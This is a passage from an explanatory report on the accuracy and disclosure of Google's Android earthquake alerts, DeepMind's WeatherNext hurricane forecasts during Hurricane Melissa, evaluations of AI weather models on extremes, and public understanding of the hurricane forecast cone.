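The results in Venezuela were more encouraging. Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 killed more than 2,000 people there on 24 June 2026, and the system sent 11.4 million alerts, according to Simon's *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (2026). Of these, 1.4 million were Take Action alerts, far more than the 469 in Türkiye. But Simon doesn't say how many people should have received one, so we can't calculate a hit rate from these figures. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*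 (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a Harvard seismologist who also works for Google on the system, pointed to hundreds of videos in which the alert sounds before the shaking starts. The videos are good evidence that some warnings arrived in time, but they don't show how many people were missed, because people who received no alert had no such video to post.

### The published record

Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues published the first comprehensive account of the system's performance, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, in *Science* in July 2025. They report that over three years the network detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, or about 11,000 in all. It delivered alerts in 98 countries, sending about 18 million a month for about 60 earthquakes.

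Three of roughly 1,300 alerted events were false, according to Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025). Thunderstorms caused two of them, because heavy thunder can shake many phones around one spot. Google's engineers responded by improving how the software models sound waves. The third occurred when a different system sent a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. The error rate of about 0.2% is very low, but it excludes alerts for real earthquakes whose shaking was too weak to matter.

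Google also attached a short survey to its alerts. Of the people who received an alert, 85% said they felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%. Stogaitis adds that more than 1.5 million people responded and that 85% of them found the alerts very helpful, as did 79% of those who felt nothing. These answers suggest that people will tolerate many unnecessary warnings. The survey could not measure missed warnings, because only people who received an alert could answer it.

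The totals for detections and false alerts do not show the 2023 failure either, because the system detected the magnitude 7.8 earthquake and sent alerts. The summary of the Science paper gives that earthquake as the upper end of the range of magnitudes detected. A reader needs the hit rate for timely Take Action alerts to see the failure. The full paper attributes the poor warnings in 2023 to "limitations to the detection algorithms".

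False alerts are much easier for outsiders to identify. On 14 February 2025, after the three years the paper covers, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for an earthquake off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that neither Brazil's public seismic network nor international monitoring institutions had any record of one. Google apologised and temporarily switched the service off in Brazil, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*.

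### What outsiders could not find out

Journalists investigated what had happened in Türkiye long before Google explained it. In 2023 a BBC team visited Adana, Iskenderun and Osmaniye, cities 70 to 150 km from the epicentre, and spoke to hundreds of people. The team found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake and only a few who had received one before the second. According to IntelliNews, Micah Berman, Google's product lead for the system, replied that the company was "confident that this system fired and sent alerts". In a later statement, quoted in PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*, he said that many factors could affect whether people received or noticed an alert, including the earthquake's characteristics and internet access.

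According to both reports, Google also said that it had sent its alert to millions of people before the first earthquake. Figures released in 2025 contradict this. About half a million phones received an alert for the first earthquake, and nearly all of those alerts were the quieter kind. The alerts that went to millions were for the second earthquake.

The BBC's interviews were strong evidence that the warning had failed, but they could not show why. The system might have failed to detect the earthquake, the phone network might have gone down, or Google might have sent silent notifications that people slept through. Each fault needs a different fix, and only Google had the server records needed to tell which one had occurred.

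Specialists were no better informed. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning in the M7.8 Türkiye earthquake* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) studied a rival service called Earthquake Network, which detects earthquakes through an app that people choose to install. A year after the disaster, the paper described Earthquake Network as "apparently the only one operating during this earthquake" and cited the BBC's investigation as evidence that Google's system had failed. Google's system had been operating, but it failed because its magnitude estimate was bad.

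The paper by Finazzi and colleagues also shows how much an operator can disclose. Earthquake Network issued its alert 12.8 seconds after the earthquake began, and warned 382 users of strong shaking, 738 of moderate shaking and 62,419 of mild shaking. Finazzi and colleagues report that users in Antakya received a warning of only moderate shaking. They also admit that a rush of new users overloaded the servers, so the service missed the second earthquake nine hours later.

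### The complaint and Google's reply

Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that she was "really frustrated that it took so long" for Google to release the information, given how many people had died. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that governments might decide not to build a warning system because Google already provided one. In interviews with the journal Nature, which TechSpot reported, Tobin credited Google with improving the system since 2023 but said the company had to be very open about how the system works so that civil authorities could judge it for themselves. Allen Husker, a seismologist at Caltech, said that independent access to the data and algorithms would help build confidence. Richard Allen, a Berkeley seismologist and visiting researcher at Google, replied that the wish for openness had led to the Science paper.

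Google also replies that its service supplements national systems and does not replace them. This reasonably answers the criticism that it failed to warn everyone. Türkiye had no national public system in 2023, and even a poor warning service may be better than none. The reply is a much weaker answer to criticism about disclosure, because Google's alert may be the only one people get where there is no national system. Stogaitis calls the system "a global safety net". A government deciding whether to pay for seismic stations needs to know how often the system fails, especially in the largest earthquakes.

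The difficulty of the work also explains little of the delay. Google could have released the number of alerts of each type, the times they went out and the magnitude estimates behind them without waiting for a careful scientific paper, which takes time. Those figures would not have revealed its algorithms or its users' locations, which it had reason to protect. In Venezuela, a member of the team made the alert totals public within about two weeks. If Google had released the equivalent figures in early 2023, Turkish authorities would have known that the alarm had hardly sounded and that they could not count on it in the next large earthquake.

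### Changes since 2025

Google has added a third level, "Be Ready", for people expected to feel light shaking in what it calls a significant earthquake. This alert may override Do Not Disturb, so it could wake some people who fall outside the Take Action area because the magnitude estimate is slightly low. It would probably have made little difference in the first 2023 earthquake, since an event estimated at magnitude 4.9 is unlikely to count as significant. Google also says it has halved the typical error of its first magnitude estimate, from 0.50 to 0.25. That figure is a median over many mostly moderate earthquakes, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in the rare ones above magnitude 7.

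In October 2026 Google expanded the service from 98 to more than 200 countries and regions, according to Digital Trends' *Google is bringing Android earthquake alerts to more than 200 regions*. Google warns that the system may miss some earthquakes and that some alerts may arrive late.

Google now discloses results faster and in more detail. The study of the April 2025 earthquake appeared about 15 months after the event and includes the unflattering figure for Take Action. But Google still chooses which earthquakes to report on and when, and it does not appear to have committed to publishing its missed warnings by a deadline. In 2025 the BBC asked Google how the system had performed in that year's earthquake in Myanmar, and had received no reply by the time its article appeared.

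## Hurricane Melissa and the AI forecast model

Hurricane Melissa hit south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 185 mph, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). No stronger hurricane on record has struck the island. Days earlier, while Melissa was still a weak storm, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had forecast that it would become extremely powerful. The forecasts went to the US National Hurricane Center in Miami, rather than straight to phones as Google's earthquake alerts do. A human forecaster there decided how much weight to give them, although nobody at the center could fully explain how the model had produced them.

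### Two ways to forecast a hurricane

A physics-based model starts with the current wind, pressure, temperature and moisture at points all over the globe, calculates what they will be a short time later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period. This takes hours on a supercomputer. Two leading examples are the American Global Forecast System (GFS) and the main model of ECMWF, the European weather centre.

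Forecasters can follow a storm through such a calculation. If the storm weakens, they can check whether dry air or wind shear (a change in the wind with height, which can tilt and disrupt a storm) preceded the weakening, and whether aircraft have measured anything similar. They cannot check every step, and the model has to approximate processes smaller than its grid, but known physical relationships connect each step to the next.

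DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, also starts from a snapshot of the current atmosphere from ECMWF. It then applies relationships it learned from a reconstruction of past weather worldwide and a record of past hurricanes, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecast takes minutes. In 2025 the model produced 50 forecasts at a time, called an ensemble, to show a range of possible outcomes.

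A forecaster can inspect the model's starting data, training data, past errors and 50 forecasts, but these do not explain why it made a particular forecast. "You don't really know how it came up with that," James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, said in Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025).

Knowing the training data can still help explain a pattern of errors. ECMWF's own learned model predicted hurricanes' tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength. Local 10 largely blames the coarse reconstruction of past weather used in training, which made the model's hurricanes weaken too quickly. Google's engineers avoided the problem by adding the recorded strengths of past hurricanes to their model's training data. The ECMWF model's good record on tracks would therefore have been a poor reason to trust its wind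 speed forecasts.

### The forecasts for Melissa

Melissa was hard to forecast partly because the winds steering it were weak. According to CEDIM's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025), it moved only 1,150 km in the 162 hours ending just after its landfall in Jamaica, an average of about 7 km an hour. The Center issues a forecast every six hours with a short discussion of the reasons for it, so there is a public record of what its forecasters thought at each stage.

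When Melissa formed on 21 October, the models forecast very different tracks. The GFS and a regional hurricane model moved the storm north-east, while others had it stall or drift west. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) noted that most members of the American, European and DeepMind ensembles kept it in the Caribbean. It put the official track between DeepMind's average and HCCA, a weighted combination of models that corrects for their past biases. It forecast "slow and steady" strengthening, to only 80 mph after five days, because of moderate wind shear and nearby dry air. Jamaica was already under a Tropical Storm Watch.

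By the afternoon of 23 October, Melissa's winds were only 45 mph and its structure had deteriorated. Yet all 50 of DeepMind's forecasts showed it becoming a major hurricane (Category 3 or stronger). Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted Category 4 winds of 145 mph within four days. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin explained that the wind shear would soon decrease and that the sea was very warm. But the storm was still tilted and would probably need at least 24 hours to straighten before it could strengthen quickly.

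According to the same discussion, DeepMind's average track had jumped since that morning from the north-east side of the range of model forecasts to the south-west side. Papin moved the official track only slightly south. The discussion told Jamaicans to rush to finish their preparations.

On the morning of 25 October, when Melissa's winds were 70 mph, about 40 of DeepMind's 50 forecasts showed it reaching Category 5, which starts at 157 mph. Papin, at the National Hurricane Center, forecast a peak of 155 mph. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote that Category 5 remained possible, but "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty."

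This caution probably made little practical difference. The discussion already warned of catastrophic flooding in Jamaica and told people to finish all preparations that day. The Center also changed its forecast soon afterwards. Reinhart, one of its senior specialists, reports in the presentation *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the Center gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Its forecast from four days before landfall put the storm's centre within 11 nautical miles of the correct position.

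Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) says that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. Papin's count of about 40 in 50 came just over three days before landfall, so any rise to nearly 100% must have come in later forecasts. If 40 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble show a Category 5 hurricane, the chance of one is 80% only if the ensemble is well calibrated, and one storm is not enough to tell whether it is.

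The Center provides forecasts to nearly 30 countries, but national authorities decide how to act on them. Google DeepMind says the long notice allowed Jamaican officials to mobilise resources and coordinate evacuations. Evan Thompson, director of Jamaica's meteorological service, said in the same account that early evacuation and better preparation save lives. The prime minister, Andrew Holness, declared the island a disaster area on the day of landfall, according to WMO's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands*.

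Reinhart gives preliminary figures of 45 deaths and $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica. It is unclear how much worse the losses would have been without DeepMind's model. Google DeepMind does not say how many people left their homes because of the earlier warning, and the Center was also using physics-based models, satellites and aircraft.

### Did the model beat the official forecast?

A whole season of forecasts is better evidence than one storm. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's own review of 2025, compared official forecasts and models on the same set of cases. The average errors for Atlantic tracks, in nautical miles between the forecast and actual positions, were:

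| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind (ensemble average) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| HCCA (weighted combination) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |

DeepMind's model had errors 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly outperformed" the Center over these periods, which understates the gap. In the eastern Pacific, it did better at longer range, with an average five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast.

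The results for intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed, were much closer. In the Atlantic, DeepMind had the smaller error at three of the eight forecast periods, the official forecast did at four, and they tied at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight. Local 10's statement that DeepMind beat the Center on intensity over most periods does not match these figures. For Melissa, Reinhart shows that the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead.

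Franklin had come to view the model more favourably before the official review came out. In his preliminary figures, DeepMind was the best model for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). His chart also showed that it had smaller Atlantic track errors than the official forecast.

Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, disagrees. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he says the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent" and is better than any individual model.

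The Center's own figures for 2025 track forecasts support Franklin. Hogsett's statement fits the older models better, since official forecasts had matched or beaten all of them over several seasons. He may also be right about consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one update to the next, but the consistency comparison by Cangialosi and colleagues does not include DeepMind.

The 2025 record has other limits. DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two Atlantic storms, and the five-day comparison rests on only 59 forecasts. Many of these describe the same storm a few hours apart, so they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests. The forecasters could also see DeepMind's output before they wrote their own forecasts, so the human forecasts may partly reflect the model's.

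In August 2026, Google researchers published a paper on the model in Nature, which Google lists as *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Google DeepMind (2026) gives the main result as three-day forecasts that are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center's 2025 Atlantic figures broadly agree for ECMWF's model, which had a two-day track error of 65.2 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's at three days. The gain over the official forecast was smaller, at about nine hours, since by interpolation the official error reached 66.5 nautical miles at about 63 hours rather than 72.

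The model's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's, according to Franklin's data in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

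Franklin nevertheless preferred the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii that month. DeepMind's forecasts had the smaller average track error, but they shifted repeatedly before settling on a more easterly track. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the correct track sooner and gave steadier timing. Emergency managers may reasonably prefer such a forecast, because ordering an evacuation, cancelling it and ordering it again could do more harm than a slightly larger average error.

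### Storms and heatwaves outside the training data

A learned model's good track record could be misleading if the next event is more extreme than anything it was trained on. Melissa is only a partial test of this. It was unprecedented for Jamaica, but it tied an existing Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall, so hurricanes of similar strength had occurred before.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind at each point on land in each calendar month. They looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records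 at many neighbouring points, so these were not all separate events.

The researchers compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The learned models were generally more accurate across all weather in 2020. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every forecast period, and the gap was widest at short range.

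The learned models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an implicit cap. If a town's record was 38°C and the temperature reached 42°C, the forecast would tend to stay too close to 38°C. Physical equations have no such limit because they also apply to temperatures a place has never had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weather services should not yet rely on learned models alone for early warnings and should keep running physics-based models alongside them.

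Other researchers have challenged the comparison. The three learned models each gave a single forecast, and developers train such models to keep the average error small, often the squared error. Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38°C, so a model trained on squared error will tend not to forecast a record above 40°C, even though the chance of one is 50%. Other developers use the absolute error, which also tends to favour forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which may be 42°C. It is fairer to compare the probabilities that ensembles give.

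*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a version of DeepMind's model. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records also closely matched how often records occurred, while the physics-based ensemble's were too low.

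This is strong evidence against the idea that learned models always do worse on unprecedented heat, but the size of their advantage is less certain. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut its complete misses to 9–16%, although the learned models still did better on the main accuracy scores. The results also depended on the data used to check the forecasts. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models still did better, but 50–52% of records were hotter than all of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

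*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also favours learned models. It statistically adjusts each model's single forecasts to fit what happened, and finds that GraphCast then beats ECMWF's physics-based model on every kind of record tested. This comparison measures how much useful information a forecast contains, but a forecaster who uses the unadjusted output will not get the full benefit.

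*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later helped to explain the conflicting results. It found that the physics-based model tends to score better when researchers count only cases when an extreme event occurred. This method ignores false alarms, which the physics-based model had more of. The learned models missed more extreme events, but generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms.

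The better model for public warnings therefore depends partly on the action threshold. If a missed heatwave does much more harm than an unnecessary warning, the physics-based model's errors may be preferable. But Biegert and colleagues traced most of the difference in scores to poor calibration rather than a weaker ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. A forecaster may be able to correct much of the poor calibration by issuing warnings at a lower forecast temperature.

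These studies give little direct evidence about hurricanes. Zhang and colleagues tested wind records over land, and Wessel and colleagues tested only heat. Wessel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones more extreme than any on record. Such storms may be too rare for a reliable comparison. The Center therefore has good reason to keep its physics-based models even if DeepMind's model continues to do better on average.

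### How the Center uses a model it cannot fully explain

The Center began using DeepMind's model before anyone could explain its individual forecasts. In an account for the National Weather Service, Hogsett says that forecasters need to understand why a model produced a result, but that a fuller answer may take a few more years. Until then, forecasters rely on testing, other models and their own knowledge of storms.

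Hogsett says that the Center and its partners thoroughly tested the new AI tools before using them in operational decisions, and that forecasters then gained experience with them during the 2025 season. By the time Melissa formed in late October, forecasters had been comparing DeepMind's forecasts with real storms for months. On 25 October, Papin gave weight to the learned models' tracks because they had been the most accurate that season.

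Forecasters also compared DeepMind's output with physics-based models. Hogsett says this is useful because the two kinds of model make different types of error. But they are not fully independent. DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, so a mistake in that estimate could affect both, much as one communications fault affected several of ShakeAlert's stations. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to go wrong on the same events. On 25 October, DeepMind's and ECMWF's learned models both forecast a track for Melissa farther south and west than the physics-based models did, but their agreement was weaker evidence for that track than it may have seemed.

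The final forecast carries the name of the person who wrote it. Papin's discussions explain what was driving the storm and give reasons for the official forecast, but they don't explain how DeepMind's model produced its predictions. The warm sea was a good reason to expect Melissa to strengthen, whether or not it played any part in the model's calculation.

A forecaster may accept the model's answer first and find plausible physical reasons for it afterwards. The discussions offer some protection against this, because the reasons they give include observations that other people can check. On 23 October, for example, Papin said the storm would need to become more upright, and on 25 October aircraft radar showed that it had. Papin was also willing to depart from the model. The official forecast followed DeepMind in predicting rapid strengthening, but stopped just short of Category 5 while the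 track was uncertain.

If DeepMind's five-day tracks continue to be up to 30% more accurate, forecasters who move only gradually towards them will sometimes give coastal towns a worse forecast. The Center should publish how often its departures from the model improve or worsen the forecast, and how they affect consistency. For now there is a good case for keeping the forecaster in charge, since the official forecast did better on Melissa's intensity and a person has to answer for the forecast.

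This arrangement requires time, which ShakeAlert lacks. The Center releases each forecast about three hours after the observations it starts from, and the hurricane may still be days away.

### Trust and documentation

Research on forecasters supports using a trial period. In *Exploring NWS forecasters' assessment of AI guidance trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two machine-learning models, for severe hail or for storm type. They asked how the model's technique, training, inputs, performance and developers, and the ability to interact with its output, affected the forecasters' trust in it. They found that forecasters come to trust a model gradually, and recommended that developers involve forecasters from the start. Google did this with its hurricane model, which its engineers developed with scientists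 at the Center and Colorado State University.

The study is small and examines what makes a model seem trustworthy to forecasters, which may differ from how accurate it is. Someone who has used a model through a run of easy storms could become too confident in it, so published error figures are a necessary check on such experience.

Wang and Qin (2026), in *From speed to trust*, argue that accuracy alone is not enough for AI forecasts of extreme weather. They propose common labels for forecasts, model cards (short documents that describe a model's training, purpose and known weaknesses) and supervised trials, or "regulatory sandboxes", for extreme events. Forecasters could have seen from a model card that ECMWF's learned model was unreliable on hurricane strength, and other weather services could tell from a label which model a forecast came from. None of the three proposals would explain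 why a model gave Melissa a particular track.

The documentation would also need to identify which version of a model produced a given forecasting record. In September 2025, midway through the season, Google updated the part of its system that tracks hurricanes, and Local 10 reports that this seemed to improve the forecasts before Melissa. In 2026 Google increased the maximum size of the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. Such changes may well improve the model, but they also make last season's errors a less certain guide to how it will perform in the next hurricane.

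## How warnings state their uncertainty

The National Hurricane Center's public storm maps include the "cone of uncertainty", a widening white shape around a storm's forecast track. The cone shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go, based on the errors of earlier official forecasts. It doesn't show how a forecaster or a model produced the new forecast. *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (Eicher, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cone first appeared in 2002 and is the most viewed graphic on the Center's website. Many people misread it, and researchers have tested other maps, words and numbers that might be clearer.

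### How the Center builds the cone

The Center forecasts where a storm's centre will be at a series of times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Around each position it draws a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years in forecasts made that far ahead. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track. In 2026, the three-day circle for the Atlantic has a radius of 95 nautical miles (176 km), because two-thirds of the Center's three-day forecasts from 2021 to 2025 missed by that distance or less.

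The circles have shrunk as forecasts have improved. The National Hurricane Center (2024) gives the Atlantic radii for 2024, and the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) gives those for 2026 and the change from 2025. In nautical miles, they are:

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41 | 70 | 102 | 151 | 220 |
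| 2025 | 39 | 67 | 100 | 142 | 213 |
| 2026 | 39 | 62 | 95 | 134 | 200 |

At any one of these times, the centre of the storm should be outside its circle about one time in three. In 2024 the Center also reported that a storm's entire five-day track stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time. This second measure ignores most timing errors. A storm that follows the forecast path at half the forecast speed will stay inside the cone, even if it is far from its forecast position.

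The calculation uses only forecast positions and actual positions, so the Center could replace every model it consults and still draw the cone the same way. The circles would adjust slowly, however, because their sizes are based on five years of errors. Forecasters began using DeepMind's model in 2025, so only one of the five seasons behind the 2026 cone includes forecasts made with it.

The circles are also the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season. Model forecasts of Melissa's track varied widely when it formed, but its circles were no larger than those of a storm for which all the forecasts matched. Skeptical Science's *Building a better hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’* makes the same criticism using Hurricane Ian in 2022. Ian approached Florida almost parallel to the west coast, so a small change in its angle would have moved its landfall far north or south. A two-thirds chance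 can be correct on average over many storms but too high for the one approaching.

### What the cone leaves out

The cone covers only the path of the storm's centre. It does not show the storm's size, how far the sea will rise or how much rain will fall, and dangerous winds and floods can extend well beyond the cone. Better track forecasts can make this problem worse by narrowing the cone. Its five-day circle shrank in area by about 17% between 2024 and 2026, but hurricanes did not become smaller, so more of the people in danger will now be outside the cone.

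The Center has separate products for storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm drives ashore. Its flooding map shows the depth that water has a 10% chance of exceeding at each place, which the Center describes as a reasonable worst case. This map is easier to use for a decision than the cone. A family that would leave home for a 10% chance of water in the living room can compare the depth on the map with the height of their floor.

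In August 2024 the National Hurricane Center began testing a cone graphic that also colours inland areas under a hurricane or tropical storm watch or warning, according to its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2024). Earlier maps had marked only the coast. The new version became standard in May 2026. It also uses one shading for all five days of the forecast, whereas the older graphic had a dotted section that many people misunderstood.

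The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) describes a second experiment, begun that year, in which the cone uses ellipses instead of circles. The length of each ellipse reflects how far storms have run ahead of or behind the forecast, and its width reflects how far they have strayed left or right. The Center uses the 90th percentile of each error and expects the storm's centre to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time.

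That figure may be too high, depending on how the Center combines the two errors. If it uses the two 90th percentiles as the axes, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that both errors are within their limits is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Those limits form a rectangle, and the ellipse leaves out its corners, so the chance that a storm stays inside the ellipse is only about 74%. The Center could settle the matter by publishing how often past storms stayed inside the ellipses.

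### How people read the map

Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, showed the older graphic to 2,847 Florida residents in an online survey and asked whether various statements about it were true. These were some of the common mistakes:

| Mistaken answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| The graphic shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
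| The graphic shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| Areas outside the cone are not expected to suffer damage | 48% |
| The cone shows every possible path of the storm's centre | 48% |
| The dotted section shows the storm at its largest | 58% |

Only 18% of respondents answered all four questions about the cone itself correctly. The questions were true-or-false, so someone who guessed would get each one wrong half the time. The two results of 48% were therefore scarcely better than guessing, on points that could affect whether people prepare. They do not prove that nearly half of respondents firmly believed they would be safe outside the cone or that the storm could not leave it. The result for the dotted section was worse than guessing, which suggests that the design misled people.

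Some of the answers are hard to interpret. When Evans and colleagues asked about the letters on the map, more people said they would be "most worried" by D, for a tropical depression, than by M, for a major hurricane, so some respondents may have misunderstood the ranking. The sample was also younger and better educated than Florida's population.

Experiments help explain why people make these mistakes. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr showed 179 University of Utah students either a cone or a bundle of lines, each a possible track. The students judged how large or how strong the storm would be if it reached an oil rig marked on the map. Those who saw the cone expected more growth in both size and strength. Afterwards, 70% of them said that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over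 time, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines. Most viewers of the cone apparently thought it widened because the storm was growing, when it widened because the forecast became less certain.

The lines produced a different error, in which readers sometimes expected more damage at a place because a line crossed it. In a second experiment, 43 students looked at two oil rigs and chose which would suffer more damage. They chose the rig farther from the middle of the forecast in 304 of 688 trials when only that rig lay on a line, but in 12 of 688 when only the nearer rig did. The lines are a sample of possible tracks, so a gap between two of them is not a safe place. A third experiment, which let students answer that the damage would be equal, gave a similar result.

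A moving display may avoid some of this. Witt, Clegg and colleagues (2020) found in *Dynamic ensembles versus cones of uncertainty* that animated tracks made people more willing to consider evacuating towns farther from the most likely path. This would help people who wrongly feel safe outside the cone, but more caution doesn't always mean more accurate judgment, since a display that encouraged everyone to leave would also cause many unnecessary evacuations.

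Redesigning the hurricane forecast cone has achieved little so far. Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, tested the existing graphic against two redesigns. One had a blurred edge and an explanation of how to read the map. The other used darker shading where the storm's centre was more likely to go, and had a separate map for watches and warnings. Forty-three students looked at forecasts for nine storms in each design and divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought each storm would go. Neither redesign brought their answers closer to those of three experienced meteorologists. The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight improvement, but its results give no reason to expect a large one.

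Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports mixed results for the inland colours that became standard in 2026. People in Florida and Georgia who saw the new map were better at identifying areas under a watch, but not those under a warning. They did not see the storm as more dangerous or report stronger intentions to protect themselves. The change is still worthwhile if it helps people learn that their county is under a watch.

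Eicher and colleagues tested adding numbers to hurricane forecast graphics. In an online survey, 1,058 Floridians saw either the ordinary cone graphic or one of four prototypes that showed the probability of landfall in each region and the strongest storm residents could reasonably expect there. The forecast came from a real storm, Elsa, under a false name. There were few significant differences between the graphics, but people found three of the four prototypes harder to understand than the cone. After the researchers revised the prototypes, the new versions improved understanding of some parts of the intensity forecast. Familiarity may explain part of the cone's initial advantage, since more than half of the respondents had lived in Florida for over 20 years.

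### Words, numbers, ranges and impacts

Forecasters often describe uncertainty in words, but people attach very different probabilities to the same word. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006), interpretations of "possible" cover most of the scale from 0 to 100%. Interpretations also depend on the hazard. Mylne's *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), a review for the UK's weather service, the Met Office, notes that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%.

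The simplest remedy is to put a number beside a word such as "possible". Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, began a systematic review with 327 studies of how people respond to probabilities. Their later advice, as Mylne summarises it, is to write "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)" rather than leaving "possible" on its own. They found that neither percentages nor frequencies such as "1 in 5" were clearly better.

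In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examined 17 reviews of research on risk communication and similarly found that numbers generally worked better than verbal descriptions, and that a combination may work best. But twelve of the reviews focused on health, and one of the others was by Ripberger and colleagues, so this is only partly independent support for using numbers in weather warnings.

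A number is ambiguous if the reader does not know what it refers to. Many people cannot correctly explain a 30% chance of rain, and some think it will rain on 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. But Ripberger and colleagues describe one study in which most people chose the right meaning when the researchers worded it as the share of simulations that predict rain. People also tend to think an event is more likely near the end of a forecast period, even if the forecast gives no reason to. A warning should therefore name the event, the place and the period, as in "a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in this town before Friday evening".

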